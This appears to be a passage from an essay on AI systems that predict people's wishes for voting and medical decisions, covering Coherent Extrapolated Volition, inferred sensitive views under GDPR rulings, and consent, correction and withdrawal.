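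The argument is much weaker for voters, because someone can ask them. A shorter ballot, a reminder, or a random sample of citizens with time to study the question could be used instead of a delegate's vote. People who don't vote may have no influence on the result, but some abstain on purpose, and a delegate that votes for everyone who stays silent would take that choice away.

### Present answers or considered ones

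So far, the aim has been to predict the answer a person would give now. Substituted judgment goes slightly further, because it means predicting what an unconscious patient would decide if they could understand the situation. A system could go further still and try to predict what someone would want if they were better informed and had thought carefully.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took this idea to an extreme in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim to do. In his example, someone who wants a diamond chooses box A because they think the diamond is inside, but it's in box B. They want box A in one sense and box B in another. Under his proposal, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had developed further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where these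 extrapolated wishes agreed.

The example is an easy case because the person's goal stays the same and only a factual belief changes. Reflection on moral questions can change the goals themselves. Someone who is unsure about eating meat might give it up after working in a slaughterhouse, or become more comfortable with it after living among herders who depend on their animals. Both experiences are informative, and their order could affect the person's conclusion. A system that predicts this person's considered view therefore has to choose which experiences to assume and in what order, and that choice may determine the answer.

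Yudkowsky anticipated that people's extrapolated wishes might conflict, so he wanted the AI to act only where they agreed. This is a sensible precaution, but it could leave the system with no answer to the controversial questions on which people most want guidance. Nobody can check the prediction either, which is a deeper problem. If someone rejects what a model predicts they would want after reflection, the developer can always reply that they haven't reflected enough.

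A more modest version can be tested. If a patient refuses a drug because they have confused it with another, a system could predict what they would say after learning of the mistake. Researchers could correct the same mistake for other patients and see whether similar predictions come true. For votes and consultations, there is a strong case for predicting people's present answers, since participants can recognize these as their own or dispute them.

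### Inferring views that people kept to themselves

People sometimes leave a question blank because they don't want others to know the answer. A model that fills the gap may reveal someone's religion to an employer or their political dissent to the police. It can infer these from the person's harmless opinions, because other people's answers show which harmless opinions go with the sensitive ones. A wrong guess can also endanger the person if someone acts on it.

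The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers some protection by restricting the use of data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and several other sensitive matters. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these restrictions also cover information that reveals such matters only indirectly. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including information about each person's partner. As Inside Privacy explains, the Court found that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because it could reveal someone's sexual orientation.

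According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the ruling covers any personal data that could indirectly reveal sensitive information, including political views. To use such data, an organization needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of the GDPR's special grounds for sensitive data, such as the person's explicit consent.

Baker McKenzie lists two later rulings on the same question. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In a 2024 case, it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, even though customers might be buying the medicines for someone else.

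Together, these rulings suggest that a model's guess about a named person's politics or religion counts as sensitive data even if it is uncertain or wrong. That would apply to many predictions in this field. A platform that asks people about bus lanes and then predicts their views on abortion would probably need explicit consent for the prediction, and consent to the original survey might not be enough. Published totals that can't be traced to anyone are not personal data, but a platform may have to predict individual views to calculate them.

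Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could reduce the risk by running on a hospital's own computers, so that no personal data would have to leave the building. But the hospital could still learn things a patient never meant to tell it. Emails also contain other people's words and secrets, and the patient can't consent on their behalf.

### Consent, notice, correction and withdrawal

Earp and colleagues want people to give permission before they lose capacity and to specify which material a predictor may use. Someone could allow medical records but exclude social media, or exclude posts more than ten years old. If nobody obtained consent in time, Earp and colleagues would let a surrogate give it or limit the system to public material. Most people never write down their treatment preferences, so many patients would probably fall into this second group, and the fallback deserves as much scrutiny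 as the ideal procedure.

Consent means little unless people know what the system has predicted about them. A patient who agrees to a P4 at 50 may assume that it understands her, when it has inferred from some old emails that she would refuse a ventilator. The best proposal comes from two of the P4's critics, Ballantyne and Style, whom Earp and colleagues cite with approval. They suggest using the system to draft a person's advance directive, the document that records their treatment preferences, while the person can still read and change it. The person could also discuss the draft with their family. Once the person has approved it, doctors can follow the patient's own instructions instead of a prediction.

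The same approach would suit delegates that vote. A delegate could show its user how it intends to vote and why, leave enough time for corrections, and leave the vote blank if the user hasn't approved it. This would take more of people's time than full automation, but less than studying every proposal from scratch. Users may still approve suggestions without reading them, so organizers should occasionally ask people for their own answer before showing the delegate's.

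People also need to be able to withdraw their permission. The GDPR requires organizations to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. For a voter, this could mean being able to dismiss a delegate at any time before the vote closes. A patient can't withdraw permission after losing capacity, so a hospital would need to review the permission regularly while the patient is well and record any objection where doctors will find it in an emergency.
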